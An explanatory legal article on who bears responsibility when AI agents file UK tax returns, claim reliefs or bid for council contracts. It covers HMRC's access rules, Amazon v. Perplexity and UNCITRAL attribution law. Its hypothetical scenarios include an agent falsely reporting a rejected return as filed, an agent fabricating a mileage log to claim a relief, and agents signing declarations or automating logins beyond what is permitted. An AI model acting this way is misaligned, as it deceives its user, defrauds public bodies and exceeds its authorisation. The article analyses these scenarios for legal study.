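# Who is legally responsible when AI agents file, pay, claim and contract with public bodies

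## What has to be decided when an AI agent deals with a government system?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps and takes actions, such as submitting a form, without a person approving each one. People and firms can use one to file a tax return, pay the tax due, claim a relief or a benefit, or bid for a public contract. When the agent gets something wrong, the consequences may fall on the person who instructed it, a company that built the software, or the public body. The rules that decide this mostly predate AI and come from several branches of law.

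These questions are more pressing for an AI agent than for a chatbot, because an agent acts directly. A language model on its own only produces text, and a person has to read it and act on it before anything happens (Riedl and Desai, 2025, *AI Agents and the Law*). One of the paper's examples is a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. That is a small private loss, but the same kind of software can send a signed declaration to a tax authority. The British government also plans to test agents that fill in forms and complete applications to public services, with a possible national launch from late 2027, according to its press release *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*.

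### One submission, step by step

Suppose a woman in England has a part-time job and runs a small café that takes in about £28,000 a year. In a single instruction, she tells an AI agent to file her tax return for 2026/27, claim every relief, and bid for the council's catering contract.

Her return goes to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which is moving the self-employed and landlords onto commercial software through its Making Tax Digital programme. The programme became compulsory in April 2026 for those with more than £50,000 of income from self-employment and property, according to HMRC's *Digital record keeping notice for Making Tax Digital for Income Tax*. The threshold drops to £30,000 in April 2027 and £20,000 in April 2028. The café owner's income is between the last two thresholds, and she has joined voluntarily. Her return is due by 31 January 2028.

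Before the agent can send anything, it needs permission to access her tax account. HMRC's *User-restricted endpoints*, a guide for developers, sets out the procedure. The software sends her to an HMRC page, where she signs in with her own details, passes a two-step check and agrees to a list of things the software may do. HMRC then issues a single-use code that expires after ten minutes. The software exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to each later request. The token lasts four hours, and the software can keep renewing it for 18 months, but she can cancel the permission at any time. The software never receives her password, and HMRC (2026) treats products that ask for it as in breach of its terms. Defra's *User-restricted endpoints* describes the same arrangement at the environment department, with a one-hour token.

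A valid token is good evidence that she gave this software access, but it is no evidence that she has looked at any particular figure. In the 18 months the token lasts, an agent could prepare and file a whole return that she never opens.

With the token, the agent can use HMRC's API (application programming interface), which lets software exchange data with HMRC's system without anyone using a web page. *Setting standards for tax software* (Dodwell, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares the older filing method to posting an envelope and an API to a telephone call, because an API carries data both ways. The agent now assembles the return. HMRC supplies her wages and the tax her employer deducted, and the quarterly updates that Making Tax Digital requires have already supplied the café's takings and costs. *End of year tax returns under Making Tax Digital* (2026), a guide from the Low Incomes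 Tax Reform Group (LITRG), lists what remains: removing the private part of the expenses, adding other income such as savings interest, and claiming allowances and reliefs. The agent then asks HMRC's system to calculate the tax.

The declaration comes next. LITRG's guide assumes a person who agrees the calculation and then confirms that the information is complete and correct. In HMRC's *Individual Calculations (MTD) API*, however, software can send the final declaration as another message. Under HMRC's *Directions under regulations 3(3) to 3(6) and 5(3)*, which apply to volunteers, either the volunteer submits the return and completes the declaration electronically, or her "authorised agent" (here, an accountant or other adviser) submits it after sending her a copy and getting her written confirmation that it is correct. HMRC's *Directions under regulation 3(3) to 3(6)* (2026) set out the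 same steps for people outside the programme. An AI agent that completes the declaration unprompted fits neither case well, because the café owner has not ticked anything or appointed an adviser who must show her the return first.

HMRC's system responds to each API request with a numeric code. Codes from 200 to 299 mean success, although 202 means that the system has accepted the request but is waiting for further action. Codes in the 400s mean an error in the sending software, and codes in the 500s mean an error on HMRC's server. The response matters legally because, under *The Income and Corporation Taxes (Electronic Communications) Regulations 2003*, as first made, information does not count as delivered unless the official computer accepts it. An agent can therefore send a return on time without it legally counting as delivered.

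The IRS, the American tax authority, separates receipt from acceptance more visibly. It notifies the sender at once that a transmission has arrived, and within 24 hours produces a second message that accepts or rejects each return and gives the number of any rule the return broke. In Britain, accountants and software companies told Dodwell and colleagues that confirmation can take several hours near a deadline.

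Paying the tax takes a separate instruction from filing, with its own dates. Under the 2003 regulations, money is presumed to have reached HMRC if HMRC's computer recorded it, and not to have reached HMRC if the computer has no record, unless someone proves otherwise. The catering bid goes to a different public body, the council. The agent fills in the council's form, enters a price per meal and submits it. If the council accepts, the two sides have a contract.

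### Who might have to answer

The user is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts, here the café owner. British tax law starts by holding her, as the taxpayer, responsible for the accuracy of what she sends, according to Dodwell and colleagues. Which?'s *4 ways AI can help with your tax return* includes a statement from HMRC that the same applies to customers who use AI tools.

She may also have a professional adviser who runs the software for her. Dodwell and colleagues found that the letters setting out an adviser's work for a client generally don't cover what happens if the software fails. Advisers said they would probably take responsibility towards the client and then pursue the software company themselves.

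The maker is the company that built or supplies the agent. According to the same account, makers of tax software work hard at accuracy, but their standard terms disclaim liability for it. The maker may have built the agent on an AI model from a separate company, the model developer. HMRC addresses its *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer* to the maker, and expects the maker to put strong controls on any model it uses. HMRC also expects software that uses generative AI to "support, not replace, human judgment", which is hard to reconcile with an agent that files by itself.

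Finally, the public body designs the interface and sometimes supplies part of the calculation. HMRC requires self-assessment software to use HMRC's own tax calculator, even in the small number of cases where the calculator may be wrong. If the government builds its own agent, as it plans to, the agent's maker and the public body could be the same institution.

The AI agent is not on this list because it has no money of its own and no liberty to lose. Riedl and Desai give the example of a human agent who is allowed to spend up to $100 on sending a parcel but spends $150. The human may have to pay the extra $50, and could face criminal penalties for worse conduct. When the agent is software, any rule that relies on disciplining the agent has to apply to somebody else.

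It can be hard even to establish whose system failed. Dodwell and colleagues describe tax returns that would not go through. HMRC's software team could not discuss the taxpayer's file with the developer, who was not her authorised adviser, and ordinary helpline staff did not understand the software. Some of these cases stalled until people used personal contacts inside HMRC to resolve them.

### Four separate questions

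One thing to decide is whose act it was, a question lawyers call attribution. For a tax return, the 2003 regulations as first made say that if someone delivers information electronically on a person's behalf, she is treated as having delivered it herself unless she proves that it happened without her "knowledge or connivance". *The Income Tax (Pay As You Earn) Regulations 2003* have the same rule for payroll filings. The drafters presumably had accountants and payroll clerks in mind. A large part of the subject is how far such rules cover an AI agent that the user switched on and then left alone.

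Whether a return is valid has to be decided separately from whose return it is, because a person's own return can still be defective. Taxation's *No Bill of Rights breach* (2015) reported that a taxpayer named Pendle sent in his return on time but refused to sign the declaration, arguing that signing would give away his constitutional rights. HMRC sent the form back and later charged a penalty. The form asked him to declare that the return was correct and complete, and that he understood he might face penalties and prosecution for false information. Tax Journal's *Tax penalties and the Bill of Rights* gives the tribunal's reasoning, which was that statute requires only the first declaration and Pendle had not signed it by the due date.

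The *Taxes Management Act 1970* requires "the person making the return" to declare that the return is correct and complete to the best of that person's knowledge. If software completes the declaration and the taxpayer has never read the return, it is unclear whose knowledge the declaration refers to.

Liability, meaning the duty to pay, repay or suffer a penalty, has to be decided separately because it does not follow automatically from attribution. Unpaid tax, a late-payment charge and the cost of correcting the records may fall on different people, and whoever pays first may be able to recover some of the money from someone else. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that, under a recent California statute, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability and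 argue that others share the fault, so the court must still decide who owes what.

Punishment depends on other facts, usually what a person knew or how careful she was. According to Which?, HMRC may fine someone for mistakes if she has not taken reasonable steps to check what she submits. Other rules, including important American ones on false claims, apply only to a person who knew that a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. US lawyers call this knowledge requirement scienter. It is harder to apply when an AI agent is involved, because the agent can produce a false statement that no human knew to be false.

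### Why a tax return differs from a private bargain

If the café owner's agent orders too much flour, she and the supplier can settle the matter however they like. The supplier might, for example, take the flour back out of goodwill. She and the tax authority have much less freedom to do this if the agent makes a mistake on her tax return.

The taxpayer never agreed to file. The 1970 Act lets HMRC require a return by notice and fixes the date for delivering it. According to HMRC's *Submit your tax return*, a missed deadline under Making Tax Digital brings a late submission penalty, which becomes a financial penalty after enough penalty points. The official who receives a bad return cannot simply ignore it either. The Act as passed put income tax under the "care and management" of the tax commissioners, which leaves them discretion over how to collect it. But a tax authority has to collect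 what Parliament has imposed, and lacks a private creditor's freedom to forgive a debt at will.

The declaration also makes a mistake more serious. A taxpayer who gets a number wrong has formally confirmed to the state that it was right to the best of her knowledge, on a form that warns of penalties and prosecution, whereas an ordinary buyer who gets one wrong has made a poor offer. Many benefit claims require a similar declaration.

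Rules of proof also favour the public body. Unless the taxpayer proves otherwise, the 2003 regulations presume that a return was sent by whoever the official computer recorded as the sender, and they treat an officer's certified printout as evidence of everything the return contained. Older British filing services produce a code computed from the return's contents, which helps a taxpayer show later what she sent. API filings have no equivalent, since encryption and tokens already protect the data from tampering in transit. But these protections don't show whether the agent entered what the user wanted. As a volunteer, the café owner must keep her own copy of the return, which she would be wise to read, until January 2033.

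The catering bid is more like the flour order, because no statute obliges her to make it and much of the law on mistakes in contracts may apply. But a council spending public money has less freedom than a supplier to excuse a mistake out of goodwill.

### Four ways it could go wrong

In each variant below, the café owner authorised the software on HMRC's page and gave the instruction quoted earlier. The agent completed any declaration itself, and the owner did not look at the documents before they were sent.

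- Variant A, a wrong figure. The agent misreads one quarter's takings of £7,200 as £6,200. The return goes through, with £1,000 too little income on it.

- Variant B, a return that never arrived. On the evening of 31 January 2028 HMRC's system rejects the return with a code in the 400s, because one entry is in the wrong format. The agent reports to the café owner that it has filed the return. She finds out when HMRC writes to her about a missed deadline.

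- Variant C, invented facts. Looking for reliefs, the agent comes to the mileage allowance for business driving. It has no mileage records, so it composes a log of 4,000 miles of deliveries that nobody drove, and claims for them. HMRC's guidelines warn developers of this tendency in generative AI, to produce information that seems to make sense but is made up.

- Variant D, a misplaced decimal point. The council wants 3,000 lunches over a year. The café owner's price is £6.40 a meal, which comes to £19,200. The agent enters £0.64, which comes to £1,920. The next lowest bid is £5.90 a meal, and the council accepts hers.

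## On what terms do governments let software act for someone?

In all four variants, the agent reached the café owner's tax account through HMRC's API, with a token. She could instead have given the agent her user ID and password and let it sign in to HMRC's website and click through the screens as she would. AI agents that operate a web browser can work this way on many sites without the site owner's cooperation. The agent may have to submit the catering bid this way, if the council takes bids only through a web page with no API.

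The choice of route affects what anyone can prove later. With the API, HMRC can tell which product sent the return, which taxpayer gave it access and what she allowed it to do. If an agent signs in with the café owner's password instead, HMRC's records may show only her. The 2003 regulations presume that the recorded sender is the real one, and to rebut that she would probably have to admit handing over her password. But HMRC can hardly argue that it relied on her authorisation of the agent if it never knew that an agent was there.

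### HMRC's rules on passwords and automation

Under HMRC's policy paper of 27 May 2026, nobody may share HMRC sign-in details for any purpose or ask another user for them. If a product collects the details through its own sign-in page, HMRC treats the customer as having shared them. The same rule applies to accountants, who may look at a client's data only through their own account and with the client's authorisation. Users may let a browser fill in a password they have saved.

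A separate rule covers what software does once it has signed in. The terms of Government Gateway, the sign-in system for HMRC's online services, forbid "automation tools". HMRC uses the phrase for software that simulates a human user, for example through browser automation, scripted sign-in or screen scraping (copying data from displayed web pages). The ban applies whether the tool enters data or only reads it.

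Together, these rules shut out most browser agents. If the café owner runs one on her own laptop, where the browser has saved her password, the sign-in might be acceptable because she hasn't given anyone the password. But the agent breaks the terms as soon as it starts moving through the pages. Filing through an API breaks neither rule.

HMRC may block the account if it detects unsafe access. It accepts that this could disrupt filing and leave taxpayers at risk of penalties. If HMRC blocks the café owner's account on 30 January, her return is still due the next day.

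The ban is not entirely settled. Ross Martin's *HMRC tightens stance on sign-in details and automation tools*, written for tax advisers, explains that many firms already use automated tools to log in to their own HMRC accounts and scrape clients' data into a single dashboard. HMRC's APIs don't yet supply everything these firms legitimately need. HMRC acknowledged these workarounds in May and promised "greater clarity later this year" on how safe automation should operate. HMRC (2026) had not updated the paper by June, so readers relying on it may want to check whether later guidance has replaced it.

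### What HMRC requires of software firms

A firm that wants its product to use the live APIs must apply through HMRC's Developer Hub. HMRC's *Terms of use*, as they stood in June 2026, require the firm to name a responsible individual and show that it is officially registered. The firm must encrypt access tokens and customers' personal data, and report any security breach to HMRC within 72 hours. If it runs the software as an online service, HMRC also asks whether anyone has tested it by trying to break in. Software that uses the Making Tax Digital APIs for VAT or income tax must also send "fraud prevention data", such as details of the device and connection used for a submission.

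HMRC therefore has someone to contact when an agent causes a problem. But its application questions do not cover whether a person approves each submission, which HMRC leaves to its separate guidelines on generative AI.

HMRC also states that the terms are "not a legal relationship" between it and any developer. Its sanction is to withdraw access to the APIs, temporarily or permanently, which could leave the developer's customers needing another way to file. A firm may advertise its software as "HMRC recognised", but HMRC forbids the words "approved" and "accredited", so customers can't treat recognition as HMRC's assurance that the software gets returns right.

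### Signatures and identity in the United States and Australia

Permission to use an account is different from an appointment to act for its owner. A British taxpayer who appoints an adviser by letter must sign the letter and give the adviser's name and address, according to HMRC's *Issue 136 of Agent Update*. An AI agent has no address. The café owner could name the company that makes it, but the company would then take on an adviser's role, which few software sellers would want.

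The American forms make the same distinction more explicitly. A taxpayer who pays a preparer to file electronically can sign the IRS's Form 8879, which authorises the preparer to enter or generate a PIN as her signature. On the form she declares, under penalty of perjury, that she has examined a copy of the return and that it is correct to the best of her knowledge. The preparer needs the signed form before sending the return. A power of attorney on Form 2848 can appoint only individuals eligible to practise before the IRS. Form 8821 can name a company, but it only lets the company see tax information, not sign a return or argue the taxpayer's case. None of the three forms has a place for naming software as the taxpayer's representative.

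The US system is weakest when a taxpayer prepares her own return with commercial software. She signs with a five-digit PIN she chooses, and generally proves her identity with her date of birth and either a figure from last year's return or last year's PIN. An agent with access to her files could supply all of these. The IRS would then hold a valid-looking signature on a return she had never examined, much as HMRC would in the café owner's case.

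Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026) reported that two Australian officials thought their agencies were a long way from dealing with citizens' agents directly. Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, told a conference in September 2026 that people would eventually ask a personal agent to fill in their tax return, and that it would deal with the government's own agents. Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of the benefits agency Services Australia, said that proving who someone is rem

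ained a problem because "we don't have the plumbing necessary for agentic identity". He also asked what the government's responsibility would be if a person set up an agent without suitable limits.

HMRC's tokens solve only part of Thorpe's problem, because they don't show whether the taxpayer or the agent sent a given return. Some researchers propose registering agents individually to fix this.

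### The British government's own agent

A government can avoid some of these difficulties by supplying the agent itself. In *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, the British government described an optional agent that might one day update a person's address on their digital driving licence, register them with a new doctor and add them to the right electoral roll. It asked AI companies to help build a prototype over six to twelve months, and said it would keep ownership of the product and evaluate each stage before starting the next.

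The government has since chosen Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to help build and pilot the assistant for the GOV.UK website. The first users will be people looking for work. The assistant is meant to give them career advice, help them find training, explain what support is available, direct them to the right service and remember earlier conversations if they want it to. Anthropic calls it an agentic system that guides people through government processes, but doesn't mention it signing declarations or submitting claims in the announcement. The announced pilot would therefore do much less than the form-filling agent in the original plan, and most of the liability questions would arise only with that later version.

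### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading court case on browser agents is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an optional agent that can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. In October 2025 Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately hiding the agent from Amazon's systems and putting customers' data at risk. It sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), to win under the federal Act Amazon must prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

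In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping agent off Amazon until trial. It held that the shoppers' permission was not enough because Amazon had not given its own, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The ruling had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had let it in. But the same appeals court paused the order against Perplexity before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

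At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested one possible analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers.

On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order, largely because of where the software runs. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and fetches pages from Amazon as any browser does. The agent sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon argued that Perplexity was therefore directing the agent. The judges accepted that the agent depends on Perplexity's instructions, but held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. In their view the shopper enters the servers, and the agent is "a tool, not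 a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using agents, and relied on the principle that judges should read unclear criminal statutes narrowly.

The ruling is narrow. The appeals court decided that Perplexity had not accessed anything, so it did not answer the district court's question of whether a user's permission is enough when the site owner objects. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the appeals court also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as accessing the site, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other law, such as tort (civil wrongs like negligence). A developer would have a harder case if its agent ran the browser on the developer's own servers, since those servers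 would then be contacting the site.

On 18 August Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the lawsuit continues in the district court. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. That weekend it had also begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, with a pop-up message saying that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have agreed to. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that both moves rest on contract law rather than hacking law. The appeals court had said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

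If the shopper is the one who enters the site, the shopper may also be the one who breaks its terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks in a comment there whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users instead.

### Would the same arguments work against a tax authority?

The American ruling has no force in Britain, where the legal test is different. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person lacks the consent of someone entitled to control it. HMRC controls access to its systems, so the café owner's permission would not protect a company that signed in as her. She is in a better position herself, because HMRC lets her use her account. The argument would be over whether HMRC's consent covers using it through an agent that its terms forbid.

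The appeals court's reasoning might suit a tax authority. If an agent in the café owner's browser is only her tool, then she visited the site, entered the figures and broke the ban on automation. HMRC also needs contract law less than Amazon does, because the 2003 regulations let it issue directions on how people file electronically.

The taxpayer's best reply is that she has only one tax authority and a legal duty to file with it. A shopper whom Amazon turns away can use another shop, and the appeals court counted consumer choice in Perplexity's favour when it weighed the injunction. It seems wrong for a public body to demand a return, block the software she uses to send it and then penalise her for filing late.

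But this reply is fairly weak for income tax. HMRC must give her a workable way to file, but it need not accept every way, and the API lets her use an agent without giving up her password. HMRC also holds confidential data on millions of people, and an agent built like Comet would send pictures of her tax account to a private company's servers. Protecting that data is a better reason to keep agents out than a shop's wish to control how customers see its products.

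The reply is stronger where a public body offers no API, because banning software from imitating a person then bans agents altogether. It is strongest for someone who can't use the web pages unaided because of a disability, since British public bodies have a legal duty to make reasonable adjustments. HMRC's definition of automation tools, read literally, could cover an agent that such a person relies on to fill in a form.

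## When does the law treat an agent's act as its user's act?

The appeals court in Amazon's case called the agent a tool because it had to decide who had entered Amazon's servers. Lawmakers have relied on the same idea since the 1990s to decide who has made a contract when a computer sends the offer or the acceptance. If the computer is a tool, its message counts as its user's, so it doesn't matter whether a computer can consent.

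In variant D, attribution makes the café owner, rather than her software, the bidder for the 3,000 lunches. Whether she must then supply them at £0.64 each depends on the law of mistake and on any special rule the statute has for errors. Most of these statutes deal with commerce, so they fit the catering contract much better than her tax return.

### The 1996 model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws, which have no force until a legislature enacts them. Its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, published with a guide by UNCITRAL (1999), was written when firms were linking their ordering systems so that computers could send each other purchase orders in a fixed format. Under article 13, a message counts as a person's own if it was sent by that person, by someone with the authority to act for them, or by a system programmed by them or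 on their behalf "to operate automatically".

Those words fit a factory's own stock system better than the café owner's agent. She did not program the agent; its maker wrote the software for all its customers. A court could hold that she programs the agent whenever she types an instruction, or that the maker programmed it on her behalf. Either reading would make the words cover her agent, but both stretch the text.

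Article 13 also divides the risk of mistakes between sender and recipient. The recipient may treat a message as the sender's if it properly applied a checking procedure the sender had agreed to. It may also do so if the message came from someone whose relationship with the sender gave them access to the sender's means of identification, unless the recipient should have realised that the message wasn't the sender's. The recipient may assume that the message it received is what the sender meant to send, unless it knew or should have known that transmission had introduced an error. It may treat two identical messages as separate unless it should have spotted the duplicate, which could matter if an agent gets no reply and submits the same order again.

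The rule on errors would not help the café owner much. Her agent wrote £0.64 and the council received £0.64, so nothing went wrong in transmission. A note by the UNCITRAL secretariat (2026) also reports that paragraphs 3 to 6 of the article, which include this rule, "have not been widely enacted". It suggests this might be because they allocate risk, which is a matter for a country's substantive law.

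### Two American statutes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model statute for American states, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without an individual's review. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. Any kind of proof is allowed, including evidence of how well a security procedure works. The drafters' official comments treat an electronic agent's acts as those of the person using it, because the program is that person's tool. The comments add that artificial intelligence might let programs act autonomously, and leave courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

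Under the Massachusetts General Court's version of *Section 14*, which is in force, two electronic agents can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An individual can also make a contract with an electronic agent, for instance by clicking a button that she knows will complete a purchase. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms.

Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10*, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent may undo its effect if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly tell the other side about the mistake, take reasonable steps to return whatever she received, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this protection.

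This helps people who deal with machines, but not people whose own machines go wrong. Suppose the café owner were bidding in Massachusetts, on an automated page that gave her no chance to check her entries. If she typed £0.64 herself, she could use section 10 to withdraw it. If her agent typed it, she would be worse off, because no individual would have made an error in dealing with the other side's system and she would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

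Another part of section 10 could help the café owner, because it isn't limited to individuals. If the two sides have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that side may undo a transmission error that the other would have caught by following it too. For example, a council could agree to send every bidder the total price for confirmation. But the section covers changes and errors that occur in a transmission between the parties, so she would have to argue that her agent's wrong entry was one.

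Under section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract or record doesn't lose its legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to create or deliver it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. That attribution has to come from some other rule. E-SIGN also has no equivalent of UETA's exception for errors.

### The 2005 UN convention

The UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts is similarly limited. Under Article 12, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no human reviewed each action of an automated system or the resulting contract. The article has no rule for determining whose system it was. The convention's drafters assumed that a party, or someone acting for a party, would program or operate the system.

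Article 14 lets a person who makes an input error in a message to an automated system withdraw the part containing the error if the system gave her no chance to correct it. She, or the firm she was acting for, must notify the other side as soon as possible and must not have used or received any material benefit from the goods or services. Like section 10 of UETA, article 14 protects a human typing into someone else's system, and would not help the café owner with a figure her own agent entered.

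### Who "uses" an AI agent?

UNCITRAL returned to the subject in 2024 with its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Kern's *From Code to Consent* argues that the earlier UNCITRAL instruments do not adequately address AI's autonomy, and presents the 2024 law as an attempt to fill the gap. UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) gives a more specific reason for the new law. The earlier texts assumed that each party ran its own system, but parties now also use systems that other companies run and that they can control only to a limited extent.

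The law covers any computer system that can act without needing a person to review its actions or intervene. It expressly includes systems that may give different outputs for the same input, as AI agents often do. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because they didn't want to imply that a system has a will of its own.

Under Article 7, any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on applies first, including one in the rules of a platform that both have accepted. If there is none, the article attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". This avoids the difficulty over who programmed the software. It also distinguishes the user from the company operating the system, which may only be supplying a service.

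UNCITRAL's guide describes the user as the person with the strongest link to the action. Under the guide, courts should identify her objectively and need not determine what she was actually thinking. She also need not know about the system's individual operations. Relevant factors may include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, the nature and purpose of the contract, and the usual practice in the trade or between the parties.

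Most of these factors point to the café owner. She switched the agent on, told it to bid, and would earn the money from the lunches, which only her café would supply. The maker had more control over how the agent worked, but that alone wouldn't make it the supplier. A harder case would be a bidding service that finds contracts for hundreds of small firms, sets the prices itself and takes a share of the income. The maker would then be strongly linked to the price and the café owner to the contract, and the guide does not rank its factors.

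An accountant might also run the agent for her. The guide accepts that a person may use a system on someone else's behalf. Under Article 7, the accountant is the user, and the law of agency determines whether the accountant had the power to bind her.

Under article 7(3), a party can't deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. So if the agent invents a food hygiene certificate to strengthen the bid, the café owner can't disown the statement merely by proving she didn't expect it. Article 7(4) leaves the consequences of attribution to other law. The model law also doesn't affect any claim she has against the company that supplied the system.

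Under article 10, unless other law provides otherwise, a party who breaks a legal rule does not escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system. The drafters considered requiring the operator to make its system comply with the law, but dropped the idea because the operator may be a third party and the model law is concerned with the parties to the contract. The guide applies article 10 to breaches of contract as well. If the café owner's agent cancelled her food deliveries and she served no lunches, she could not defend herself simply by blaming the agent.

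### Unexpected actions

Article 8 lets the user avoid being bound by the agent's act in some cases, but it is optional. Some participants in the drafting thought a special rule was unnecessary and feared it would interfere with countries' existing law on mistake. The article also departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy of applying the same contract law whether or not the parties use computers.

Where a country adopts article 8, a party may not rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. The parties can agree on a different rule.

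UNCITRAL explains that article 8 covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders. It also applies when a system works as designed but produces an unexpected result. Article 8 is therefore much broader than the 1996 rule on transmission errors, and broad enough to cover the misplaced decimal point.

The café owner could probably meet both conditions in variant D. Under the guide, the test is what the party could have expected about the particular action, in the circumstances at the time. The council might argue that she should have expected a mistake because everyone knows AI agents make them. But if that were enough, article 8 would hardly ever help the user of an AI system, although the drafters had mainly such systems in mind. During the drafting, participants described an action as unexpected if the party, had it known, would have refused the contract or insisted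 on fundamentally different terms. A caterer charging £19,200 would hardly have agreed to £1,920.

Her price is evidence for the second condition, because it was less than a ninth of the next lowest bid. Showing that its own software had picked the winner and that no official had seen the price wouldn't help the council, because she can meet the test by showing what a reasonable person in the council's position ought to have known.

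A smaller error would be worse for her. If the agent had entered £5.40 instead of £6.40, she would still have been the lowest bidder, but the price would not have looked odd. She would lose £3,000 over the year, and article 8 would not help her. By default, the model law makes a business bear the risk of what its automated system produces, and article 8 shifts that risk only when the other side had reason to suspect something was wrong.

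UNCITRAL also considered adding a separate rule on state of mind to its model law. Contract law sometimes depends on what a party intended or knew, which is hard to establish when software made the decision. One suggestion was to infer the party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges because existing legal requirements vary so much. Singapore's courts had already faced the problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over computer trades at mistaken prices. A user's knowledge matters even more in a declaration to a tax authority, and the model law has no rule for establishing it.

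### The European Law Institute's proposals

Businesses can write attribution rules into their own contracts without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer draft terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. They are preparing the terms with UNCITRAL for the European Law Institute (ELI), which proposes improvements to European law. The draft of 28 May 2026 is not yet an official ELI position.

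Its basic rule resembles article 7. A party bears the legal effects of what its automated system does whenever the system takes an action that the party would otherwise have taken itself. The draft then offers four ways of dealing with unexpected outcomes:

- Option A frees the user from the action altogether.
- Option B lets the user object promptly, after which the two sides review the action and may agree that it doesn't bind her.
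- Option C frees the user but requires prompt notice. It also lets her accept the action if she prefers.
- Option D frees the user only if she gives prompt notice. If she doesn't, the action binds her.

The parties must also decide what counts as an "unexpected" action. They can judge the action against the purposes set out in their contract, what they could reasonably expect, or the limits the user set for her own system.

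These choices could favour the user far more than article 8 does. Suppose the café owner told her agent to charge £6.40, and her contract with the council defined an unexpected action as one that departed from her instructions. Under option A, neither £0.64 nor £5.40 would bind her, even though the council had no reason to suspect that £5.40 was wrong. Option C would also let her keep any mistake in her favour. A council would have good reason to refuse options A and C. Option B is much safer for the council, because the user's objection has no effect unless the council agrees.

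The draft also lets the parties limit which systems they may use, by listing approved products or setting technical requirements. If one side uses a different system, the contract can treat that as a breach, or make that side bear the effects and compensate the other for any loss. A public purchaser could adapt these terms for its bidding rules, although they were written for dealings between businesses.

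ELI adopted its 2025 rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts as a model for legislation. They cover both the contracts made through an assistant and the consumer's contract with its supplier, while the 2024 UNCITRAL law does not cover the supplier relationship. However, the café owner is not acting as a consumer when she bids for catering work, and a benefit claim isn't a consumer contract.

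### Which countries have adopted these rules?

The 1996 law has been the most influential. UNCITRAL lists legislation based on or influenced by it in 88 states and 171 jurisdictions. The 171 jurisdictions include the 49 American states that adopted UETA, all except New York. Legislatures can change a model law when they enact it, so the rule on attribution may differ between jurisdictions.

When UNCITRAL adopted the Automated Contracting law, the 2005 convention was in force in 18 states, and more than 30 had enacted its main provisions. Australia, for example, enacted provisions of the convention without joining it. UNCITRAL's (2026) status table of 1 September lists neither the United Kingdom nor the United States as a party.

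The same table has no column for the Automated Contracting law, so it doesn't show whether any state has enacted it. The UN General Assembly recommended the law to all states in December 2024, and the Commonwealth's own model law on digital trade, adopted in September 2025, is meant to make it easier for Commonwealth members to adopt the Automated Contracting law, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

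Mauritius has amended its electronic transactions law without adopting UNCITRAL's 2024 rules on attribution or unexpected actions. *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (Parliament of Mauritius, 2026) removes the term "electronic agent" and adds provisions that closely follow articles 12 and 14 of the 2005 convention. The Act takes effect only when the government brings it into operation by proclamation.

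### Contracts made by software in England

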